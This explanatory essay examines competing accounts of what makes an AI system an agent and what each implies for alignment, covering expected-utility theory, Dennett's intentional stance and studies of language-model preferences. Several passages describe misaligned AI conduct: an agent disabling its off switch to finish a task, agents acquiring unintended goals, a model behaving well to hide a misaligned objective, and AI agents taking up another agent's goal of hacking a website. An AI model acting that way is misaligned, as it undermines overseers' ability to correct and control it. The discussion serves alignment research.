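# What makes an AI system an agent, and how the answer changes the alignment problem

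## What an agent is taken to be, and why alignment needs to know

An agent is a system that acts to achieve goals. Philosophers have used the word mainly for people, whose actions they explain by beliefs, desires and intentions. Economists use it for anyone who chooses among options, and computer scientists for programs that work with some independence from their users. More recently it has also become a product name, and an "AI agent" is now usually a language model (a neural network that produces text) inside software that lets it browse the web, run code and work through tasks with many steps.

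The word "agent" matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Ward (2025) observes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that arguments for AI risk often rely on agency being goal-directed. Several scenarios in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) start from systems that are both generally capable and agentic. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of tests and metrics, reports that "agent" has no widely accepted definition.

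### The textbook definition and its width

Many students of AI first meet the term "agent" in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors, a screen or a network connection. A table that lists an action for every possible history of perceptions describes the agent's behaviour. Russell and Norvig call this table the agent function and distinguish it from the agent program, the concrete implementation that produces the behaviour.

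This definition doesn't mention a goal, and almost everything satisfies it. Russell and Norvig point out that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone types in 2 + 2, though this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They say explicitly that the notion is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide agents from everything else. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) concluded that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent.

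A definition this broad does no harm in a book about design, but a claim about danger needs a more specific one. Suppose someone argues that AI agents will resist being switched off, because an agent that is off cannot reach its goals. Under the textbook definition, that argument also covers calculators and payroll programs, for which it is plainly false. If it holds for any system, that is because of some property the definition leaves out.

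Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and it goes dormant after each run. A thermostat and a bacterium both qualify, as Franklin and Graesser admit with some discomfort. Thirty years later, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a deliberately restrictive definition centred on a goal specification, which excludes a robot on a fixed path because its designer chose the whole course in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves the term for an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt during multi-step tasks, and act on its environment with little or no human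 oversight.

These definitions sort systems better, but they assume we already know what it means for a machine to have a goal, which is itself the subject of much of the disagreement about agency. The assumption is present in the phrases "its own agenda", "what the agent is trying to achieve" and "plans to achieve goals".

### Goal, belief, world model and policy

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians to the field, uses a delivery drone to distinguish the parts of an agent. The drone's goal determines whether it arrives with a pizza or a bomb. But a harmless goal does not make the drone safe, because if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

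The drone's *goal* is what it acts to bring about. Its *world model* is what it takes to be true about how the world works. In Levine's notation, the model consists of a distribution p(x | z), which gives the probability of observation x in state z of the world, and a rule T(z′ | z, a), which gives the probability that action a turns state z into state z′. The mislabelled map is part of this model. The drone's *belief* is only its current estimate of the state it is in, which it cannot see directly and has to infer. Its *policy*, π(a | h), is the rule, which may include chance, for picking its next action a based on its history h, everything it has observed and done so far.

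The drone's belief about where it is can change while its world model stays the same. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be hovering over a garden or a road, and its camera then returns a grey image. According to its world model, this happens 90% of the time over a road and 10% of the time over a garden. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, its belief that it is over a road rises from 50% to 90%. If the world model is wrong about what roads look like, the drone will reach a false belief even though it applies the rule correctly.

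Someone who only watches the pizza land on the highway cannot tell whether the drone has a bad map or a bad goal. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model and a goal. But the two faults need different repairs, and correcting the map would make a drone with a harmful goal more dangerous.

### Three alignment problems

*Specifying the right goal* is the problem of stating what one wants so that a system pursuing the stated goal does what one meant. Russell and Norvig give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. It can maximise its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) relays a classification of such errors. The measure may weigh the right properties wrongly,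 substitute a different property for the intended one (dirt collected in place of a clean floor), or track the right property over too small a domain. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives an example that seems to be of the last kind, in which an agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head.

*Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the goal that a trained system pursues to match the goal it was trained on. Engineers commonly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which they score a system's actions with a numerical reward and adjust the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The system may still come to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. Thorstad describes a 2022 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent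 also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. The reward was sound, unlike the vacuum cleaner's, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Levine writes that a theory that could predict a system's effective goal from its training would be an important advance. Any such theory would first need to define what counts as the system's goal, and accounts of agency differ on this.

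*Power-seeking* is the pursuit of resources, influence and continued operation as a means to other ends. The underlying idea is instrumental convergence. As Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of further goals, so we can predict that a minimally rational agent will adopt them even if we don't know what it ultimately wants. A drone, for example, does better with a charged battery whether it carries a pizza or a bomb. Thorstad disputes that leading versions of the argument establish a risk of human disempowerment. Even the modest version applies only to systems that select actions for their consequences, which a calculator does not do.

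### Six test cases

We apply each account of agency to the same six systems. Seeing which of them qualify as agents under an account shows what it means in practice more clearly than an abstract definition does.

- A thermostat switches a heater on when a room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer. Roli's teaching slides, *Intelligent agents*, adapted from Russell and Norvig's, list it among agents without comment.
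- A bacterium swims towards food and away from poisons. Unlike the thermostat, it also builds and repairs its own body, and nobody designed it.
- A chess engine looks many moves ahead for a route to checkmate. Within the game it outplays any human, and nothing outside the game enters its calculations.
- A bare language model only predicts the next piece of text, before any training as an assistant. Its input is a stretch of text and its output a probability for each possible continuation.
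- A language model in an agent loop runs inside software that lets it act with tools, see the results and act again. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) locates the difference from a model that answers once in this closed loop between observation and consequences.
- A group of such models works together, dividing a task and passing messages. In July 2026, Levine reports, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the goal came from another AI agent and not from any human.

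The bare model and the looped model may contain the same network, so an account that calls only one of them an agent must locate agency at least partly in the surrounding software. With the group, we also have to ask how many agents there are. Franklin and Graesser described a file-maintenance program, Sumpy, made of four subagents that wander through the file system, compress files, back them up and put the program to sleep when the system is busy. They called Sumpy both an agent and a multiagent system. If they are right, a group can have a goal that we would miss by examining each member separately.

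### Three distinctions that run through the debate

People who disagree about whether one of these systems is an agent may disagree about what kind of claim that is. On one view, it means that the system has a real inner property. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the dominant philosophical version of this view to Donald Davidson, for whom behaviour is an action only if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. At a symposium recorded in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued similarly that language models reproduce patterns in linguistic data, have no beliefs or desires, and are not agents however much their behaviour resembles an agent's.

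On the other view, to call something an agent is to give a useful description of it. Ward follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting reasonably on them. For Ward, a system has agency to the extent that such a description is useful. He also describes agency as robustly adapting behaviour, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals, and he regards the two formulations as essentially equivalent. The chess engine makes that doubtful, because supposing that it wants checkmate is an excellent way to predict its moves, yet it cannot adapt to anything beyond the board.

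The choice between these views affects what would count as evidence about a system's alignment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with a misaligned internal objective may behave well when doing so serves that objective. Researchers who hold that goals are inner states can look for such an objective inside the network, while those who treat goals as descriptions have to find it in behaviour, including behaviour in situations that no test has yet produced.

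Another disagreement is over whether agency is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. Longin argues that the familiar yes-or-no criteria fail to sort AI systems, because Davidson's excludes all of them and a minimal criterion includes all of them. Under the minimal criterion, an agent is distinct from its surroundings and regulates its interactions with them by some norm. He concludes that agency must be gradual. Levine agrees that agency comes in degrees, increasing from a thermostat to a chess engine to a human who chooses and revises goals over decades, and asks what it is that increases. One available measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which an AI system still succeeds about half the time. It had reached about sixteen hours on a suite of software tasks by May 2026. As Levine says, the time horizon measures success at tasks but doesn't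 explain what a goal or a belief is.

There may also be no single quantity to measure. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor has some to a small degree, as does a robot vacuum that learns the map of a room. If they are right, describing a system as "more agentic" requires saying in which respect, and a rule that regulates AI systems above some level of agency would need to specify which capacities count.

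Agency is also distinct from consciousness and moral responsibility, though ordinary speech often conflates them. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) distinguishes "agentic" as a technical term for software from the moral agency that concerns ethicists. At the symposium, the computer scientist Tegan Maharaj argued that the forms of agency that matter for safety and governance do not require consciousness. She proposed goal-directedness, long-term planning, direct impact on the world and flexible behaviour as indicators. Patricia Gautrin, who works on AI ethics, noted that some philosophers do make subjective experience a condition of agency. They are mostly concerned with who can be a moral agent, and an alignment researcher can accept their condition, because whether a drone feels anything or deserves blame does not affect whether it will put a pizza down in traffic.

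### The competing accounts

Each of the following names a different condition for being an agent.

- An agent maximises expected utility: it acts as if it assigned a number to every outcome and chose whatever made the average highest.
- An agent is a system that one predicts best by treating it as having beliefs and goals, so that goal-directedness is something to measure in behaviour.
- An agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.
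- An agent holds a representation of its goal inside it, and that representation steers what it does.
- An agent is a predictor that acts to make its preferred observations come true. A more general theory, the free energy principle, extends this to anything with a boundary between inside and outside.
- An agent is a living system, or something like one, whose purposes come from the work of keeping itself in existence.

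## Agents as maximisers of expected utility

According to the first account, an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility, where utility is a number assigned to each outcome. The account rests on a theorem about preferences that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Some AI safety researchers have used the theorem to predict what very capable systems will be like, but critics doubt that it supports this prediction.

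### The theorem

The theorem is about choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. It has four axioms.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if it ranks A above B and B above C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as getting B for certain.
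- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, provided that the other 70% holds the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function U represents its preferences, so that it prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when U(L) is greater than U(M). The utility of a lottery is the average over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

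U(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + … + pₙU(oₙ)

Suppose a delivery drone prefers a hot pizza to a cold one and a cold one to a lost one. Set U(hot) = 1 and U(lost) = 0. By continuity, the drone is indifferent between a cold pizza for certain and some lottery between hot and lost. If that lottery has a 70% chance of hot, then U(cold) = 0.7. These three utilities determine the drone's choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over these outcomes. For example, a slow route that always delivers cold has an expected utility of 0.7, and a fast route with an 80% chance of hot and a 20% chance of lost has an expected utility of 0.8, so the drone takes the fast one.

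The scale of the utilities is arbitrary. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only by a positive affine transformation, which multiplies all the numbers by a positive constant and adds another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The drone does not have to contain these numbers or calculate with them. The theorem derives the utilities from preferences, so it applies equally to a system that computes U and to one that merely chooses as if it did.

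### From the money pump to a prediction about AI

The usual reason for accepting the axioms is that breaking them can leave an agent worse off. Take an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and ten dollars. It trades A and a dollar for C, then C and a dollar for B, then B and a dollar for A. It now has A and seven dollars, and would accept the same trades again. Each trade gave it something it preferred, yet it would have done better to refuse all three. Decision theorists call this a money pump. They call a strategy dominated if some other available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

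Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts have each reconstructed the argument from here to a claim about AI. Their two versions, combined and spelled out, are roughly as follows.

1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not pursue dominated strategies, because it would notice the loss and correct it.
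3. So the choices of a sufficiently capable agent will fit some utility function.
4. An agent whose choices fit a utility function pursues goals, with all that this implies about resources and resistance to being switched off.

The second premise is a little too strong, since an agent might leave a mistake alone if correcting it would make the agent worse off overall. But the main objections are to the first and fourth premises.

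### Almost any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputes the fourth premise. As Ronny Fernandez restates his argument in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

The first of these steps is easy to prove. Take any policy and define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. If a different action could prolong the system's life and so earn more utility later, set U to 0 for every step after the first deviation. The policy then maximises U. Even a robot whose motors are wired to a random-number generator maximises a function that gives the top score to exactly the movements it makes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior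 of advanced AI?* (2021) agrees that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, because the agent could rate its actual history above every other.

Even the victim of the money pump can be coherent in this sense, if it values the history of going round in a circle and paying for it. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what counts as an outcome. It has plainly lost if outcomes are snapshots of the world, such as holding A with seven dollars, but nobody can show that it lost anything if outcomes are whole histories. Ruling out histories altogether would be arbitrary, since people care how things come about, for example whether someone kept a promise. But if histories count as outcomes, any behaviour an observer could see is consistent with the theorem.

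Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. The function that scores each of the robot's twitches is as long as the list of twitches, whereas "a win is worth 1 and a loss 0" is short and predicts much of what a chess engine does. On this reading, a system is an agent only if a *simple* utility function accounts for its behaviour. This is a substantial condition, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not include it.

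Another reply is that selection favours systems with consistent preferences. Developers grade AI systems in training by results, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a system whose preferences lead it in circles scores poorly. Evolution selected animals in a similar way, and they mostly act as if they ranked food, safety and rest consistently. Markets add to this pressure. A firm will pay more for a system that can run a business than for one that is indifferent to how the business does, and a cautious developer cannot stop a less cautious one from selling the first kind.

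This reply seems to me​ntion a real force, but it changes the argument.

The prediction now has to rest on evidence about training and commerce, and the theorem adds little to it. The pressure from training and commerce is also limited. Training penalises only the circular preferences that a system actually runs into, and an animal or a network can get by with habits that conflict in situations it rarely meets. Buyers also pay for obedience and predictability.

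### The six cases

If any utility function is allowed, all six test cases count as agents, and so does a rock. The account distinguishes between the cases only if we fix the outcomes in advance and ask whether each system ranks those outcomes consistently.

The chess engine qualifies most clearly, because it scores positions by how likely they are to lead to a win and picks the move with the best score. Its utilities cover only positions on a board, so a superhuman engine has no reason to seize more computing power. The thermostat has only two actions and never faces a gamble, so there is hardly anything to test. One could test a bacterium by offering it pairs of nutrients and looking for cycles in its choices.

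A bare language model fits the expected-utility account badly because its outputs are predictions, not choices among states of the world. It also does not strictly satisfy completeness because, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out, a model that samples its words at random always has some chance of giving an answer that was not among the options offered. Putting the model in an agent loop gives it options with real consequences, but whether it ranks them consistently has to be tested.

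A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose three models vote on which plan to follow. One ranks the plans A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. An outsider could money-pump the group, although no single member could be money-pumped. If the group instead switches plans only when all three models agree, it avoids cycles but has no preference between many pairs of plans.

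### Gaps in preferences

The objection to the first premise rests on such gaps. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that no theorem shows what the premise asserts, that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. Some readers replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is obviously a coherence theorem, since it derives a utility function from four appealing axioms. This disagreement is partly about what to call a coherence theorem. The result describes agents that satisfy the axioms, but it does not establish that agents that violate them will lose anything, which is doubtful for the completeness axiom in particular.

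A person might prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and being a good lawyer to being a bad one, but have no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer. If she is indifferent between those two, an extra $1,000 for the writing job will make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the extra money, there is a gap in her preferences, which makes them incomplete.

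She can avoid a money pump without ranking writing against law. If she accepts any option she does not think worse than her current one, she can go from writing with the bonus to law, then to writing without the bonus, and end up $1,000 poorer. She can prevent this by accepting only options she strictly prefers to her current one. But if the only way from writing without the bonus to writing with it passes through law, she will never take it. A better rule is to swap freely but never accept anything worse than what she has already given up. She can then pass through law to gain the bonus, and no series of swaps can leave her with something worse than she had before.

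A defender of the first premise can answer that someone who follows such a rule is still maximising a utility function, one defined over her whole history of swaps. This is true, but only in the sense in which the twitching robot maximises one. To predict anything about the person's choices, the defender needs her to have a single ranking of careers, and the threat of the money pump does not force her to have one. Escaping either objection therefore exposes the defender to the other.

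Training might still select for systems with fewer gaps in their preferences. A system that often has no preference may dither or choose arbitrarily, and its trainers may reward decisiveness, though whether they do is again an empirical question.

### What language models choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented the outcomes in both orders and repeated most questions ten times. They fixed the outcomes beforehand, so a model could fail the test, which protects the study from the triviality objection.

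They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's mean is 1 higher and each variance is ½, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained preference cycles. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes as models grew larger, as the theorem requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to trade roughly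 ten American lives for one Japanese life.

That last result depends heavily on the form of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had GPT-4o compare the same countries using two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in 100% of comparisons. In a separate survey, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often shifted models' responses by more than human populations typically differ between countries.

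Mazeika and colleagues had checked for such effects and found that the rankings held up well under translation, typing errors and different phrasings, but those checks kept the forced choice between two options. The neutral answer may also be just what a model has learned to give to a sensitive question, and Mazeika and colleagues observe that a model may deny a preference when asked outright. In either case, researchers have to decide which way of asking counts before they can determine how a model ranks countries.

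Forced choice also hides gaps in a model's preferences. When models had no clear favourite, some picked "A" whichever outcome it labelled. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and average it to 50–50, which improves the fit. But a model with incomplete preferences might answer the same way, and averaging would then record its missing preference as indifference. Adding a small bonus to one option, as with the writer and the lawyer, could help distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences.

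*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test, called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, it should pick i over k at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A model with rates of 70%, 70% and 55% for these three pairs has no cycle but fails the test. Every model examined violated the condition more than a single ranking with the same random noise on every outcome could explain. This does not refute the model used by Mazeika and colleagues outright, because it allows each outcome its own variance and so can produce some violations of this kind. But the result does show that a low rate of cycles is weak evidence for a single scale of value.

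In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when models estimate what someone else wants. If a model judges that a person would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also judge that she would pay $7 to swap the pen for the mug. The models' answers did not fit this pattern, and no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

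For alignment, the most important question is whether these utilities drive behaviour outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models produce essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If an entry won, the sponsor would fund a stated outcome. Judges who could not see the promised outcome compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked high with entries written for one it ranked low.

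The high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the work. The models were able to do better, because a plain exhortation to make an effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and writing quality is only one way a preference could show. Still, an agent that maximised the fitted utilities would have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked high. The models' work therefore does not look like that of a utility maximiser, although their choices in another setting do.

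### Alignment as choosing the right utility function

If a capable AI is an expected-utility maximiser, aligning it means giving it the right utility function, either by writing the function down or by learning it from people's choices. Mistakes in the function are serious because it determines how much of one thing the agent will give up for another. If the function leaves something out, the agent will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in expected utility.

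Developers already work partly in this framework. To train an assistant, they commonly ask people which of two answers is better and fit a scoring function that predicts their judgements, which assumes that the judges share a single scale. Mazeika and colleagues propose going further by changing a model's own utilities. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played people with profiles drawn from US census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Given Zhou and Ackerman's result, better answers to such questions do not guarantee better conduct.

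The account also explains why switching an agent off is a problem. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to the agent, being switched off is worth 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9. If disabling the switch reduces the payoff by 0.02, doing so is worth 0.98, so the agent disables it. If the designer raises the value of being switched off to 0.9, an agent with a plan worth 1 still prefers to stay on, and an agent whose best plan is worth 0.8 prefers to be switched off.

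No assignment of utilities can make an agent prefer better plans to worse ones and also have no stake in whether it is switched off. Suppose A+ is the better plan, A is the worse plan, and R is being switched off. A useful agent must prefer A+ to A. To have no stake in being switched off, it must have no preference between R and either plan. If its preferences are complete, having no preference means being indifferent, so A+ is exactly as good as R, and R is exactly as good as A. By transitivity, A+ is then exactly as good as A, which contradicts the agent's preference for A+. An agent with incomplete preferences avoids this contradiction because it can prefer A+ to A without ranking either against R, just as someone can prefer a writing job with a bonus to the same job without one, but rank neither against a job in law. Thornley suggests that incomplete preferences may also be necessary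 for an agent that is meant to care about the quality of its plans only if they pass validation.

On this view, a gap in an agent's preferences, which looked like a defect in its rationality, is a feature to build in. The gap alone is not enough, because a lack of preference between outcomes does not determine how the agent will choose between gambles over them, or whether it will meddle with the switch for no reason. The gap also has to persist through training. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive across the study's 500 outcomes. If that reflects a real trend towards complete preferences, developers who want gaps will have to train for them deliberately.

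## Agents as systems best predicted by their beliefs and goals

On the second account, a system is an agent if crediting it with beliefs and goals is a good way to predict what it will do. The predictions have to be made in advance, since anyone can find a utility function that fits a system's behaviour after the fact. Daniel Dennett developed this account from the 1970s onwards, and people who ask what a chatbot is "trying" to do rely on something like it.

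### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits and the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the *physical stance*. In principle it works for anything, but in *Intentional Systems* (1971) he calls it pointless for a chess computer, which has too many physical variables for any calculator to handle. People mostly take the physical stance towards computers that aren't working, for example when they predict that a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

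Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the circuits and assumes that the machine will do what its makers built it to do. People use this stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. A player with the chess program's code could in principle follow it step by step to the computer's move, but the program may examine millions of positions on the way.

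A player who takes the *intentional stance* ignores the code as well. As Dennett explains in *True Believers* (1981), the player treats the computer as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If the computer would later lose its rook by taking a knight, the player expects it not to take the knight. This method seldom predicts the exact move, but it lets the player rule out all but perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves.

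The method has rules that stop an observer from inventing whatever belief would explain a behaviour. By default, the observer assumes the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that it has had the chance to learn. If the observer attributes a false belief, they need a special explanation for it, such as the delivery drone's mislabelled map.

Dennett then turns the method into a definition. Anything it predicts well is an *intentional system*, and having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being such a system. *Can AI systems have free will?*, by the philosopher Christian List (2025), quotes a later formulation in which the thing must be "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay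 there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that, so the lectern does not qualify. The rock and the randomly twitching robot, which counted as utility maximisers, fail for the same reason.

### Real patterns

Dennett at first left open whether describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals is true or only convenient. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) quotes Dennett's early statement that his definition "does not say that intentional systems really have beliefs and desires". He later took a firmer view, which he defended in *Real Patterns* (1991).

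Dennett's argument starts from a picture of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black bars. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, while "ten black, ten white, repeat" takes far fewer. Dennett borrows a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and concludes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

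The pattern can survive a good deal of noise. Suppose that each dot has a probability p of coming out in the wrong colour. Besides the short rule, an efficient code then needs on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits to record which dots break the rule. If p is 1%, that is about 73 bits. If p is 25%, it is about 730, which still leaves a saving. At 50% it is the full 900, and no pattern remains. So a description can be wrong about a quarter of the dots and still capture something that is there.

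Dennett thinks that descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals capture noisy patterns of this kind. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. That rule determines everything that happens on the grid, yet someone could lay out a vast configuration of cells that works as a computer and plays chess against itself. An observer who recognised the chess program could guess White's next move in their head instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The guess might be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the computer, but a shortcut this large is possible only if there is a pattern to exploit.

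This is a mild kind of realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, which Dennett considers a stronger claim than the evidence warrants. Two observers might describe the same person's beliefs differently, and each might predict her actions well enough to make money betting on them, yet they might still disagree about some drastic act. If each wins some of these disagreements and neither can find a way to improve, Dennett accepts, as many realists would not, that no deeper fact need settle which beliefs she really has.

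### How much depends on the observer

Critics object that this definition makes agency depend on the observer. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need the idea that it wants the room to be warm, though other people may find that idea useful. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. If having beliefs depends on whether it is useful to attribute them, humans would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

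Dennett answers that observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares. Countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who did not see this would be missing something true about the stockbroker.

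This reply shows that the pattern does not depend on the observer, although its usefulness still varies with the observer's knowledge and computing power. The reply also doesn't exclude the thermostat, and Dennett doesn't want it to. He grants the thermostat a few beliefs, but very thin ones, because the same device, connected differently, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Little about it makes its states concern heat in particular. As engineers gave it a camera to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it would suit fewer other tasks, and its beliefs would become more definitely about heating this room. Dennett sees no point in this progression at which real belief begins.

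That is too broad for anyone who wants "agent" to pick out systems that might be dangerous. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a stricter description by Dennett, in which intentional systems are those that the intentional stance predicts most efficiently, although the paper goes on to count any object that the stance usefully predicts. Under the stricter wording, the thermostat is not an intentional system, because "it switches on below 18 degrees" is just as accurate and simpler. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason to be strict. An animal seeks food in many ways in response to many cues, and its goal shows what these have in common, which a physiological description would not. A thermostat has one response and one mechanism, so attributing a goal to it unifies nothing.

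By the stricter standard, a chess engine is clearly an agent, though only on the board. A bacterium is marginal. If we assume it wants food, we can predict that it will swim towards sugar, but a simple rule about when it changes direction lets us predict this too, along with its swimming towards some chemicals it cannot use. A language model in an agent loop qualifies easily. Someone who knows its task can foresee that it will look for a missing file or rerun a failed test, and nobody could work this out from the network's billions of parameters. A group of models qualifies if we can predict their joint behaviour better from a shared goal than by predicting each member separately. The patterns in the group's behaviour and in each member's can all be real, so the group and its members can all be agents at once.

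### Explanatory need as evidence

List keeps Dennett's method but rejects the definition, which he expects many people to find too dependent on the interpreter. List thinks agency is a real capacity of a system. If we need the intentional stance to explain what the system does, that is evidence of the capacity but not the capacity itself. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability to drive. On List's version, unlike Dennett's, beliefs and goals could predict a system's behaviour very well without the system being an agent.

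A common objection is that an AI system cannot have goals because it only executes an algorithm. According to List, the same reasoning would rule out goals in people, whose cells are also mindless mechanisms. Even if we correctly describe what someone's neurons did, it can still be true that she went out in order to vote.

He also offers a test of whether a system's goals cause its actions. It belongs to his account of free will, which requires intentional agency, a choice between alternatives, and control over one's actions. A system has control if its beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does. Such a state is the difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

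- if the system were not in that state, it would not perform the action;
- if it were in that state in other, similar circumstances, it would perform the action there too.

A committee member raises her arm to vote yes. Without the intention to vote yes, she would have kept her arm down. With the same intention, she would also have raised it in a different chair or a minute later. If one neuron in her brain had been in a slightly different state, she would still have meant to vote yes and raised her arm, so the action didn't depend on the exact state of her brain. The intention is therefore the better explanation, even though neurons carry it out.

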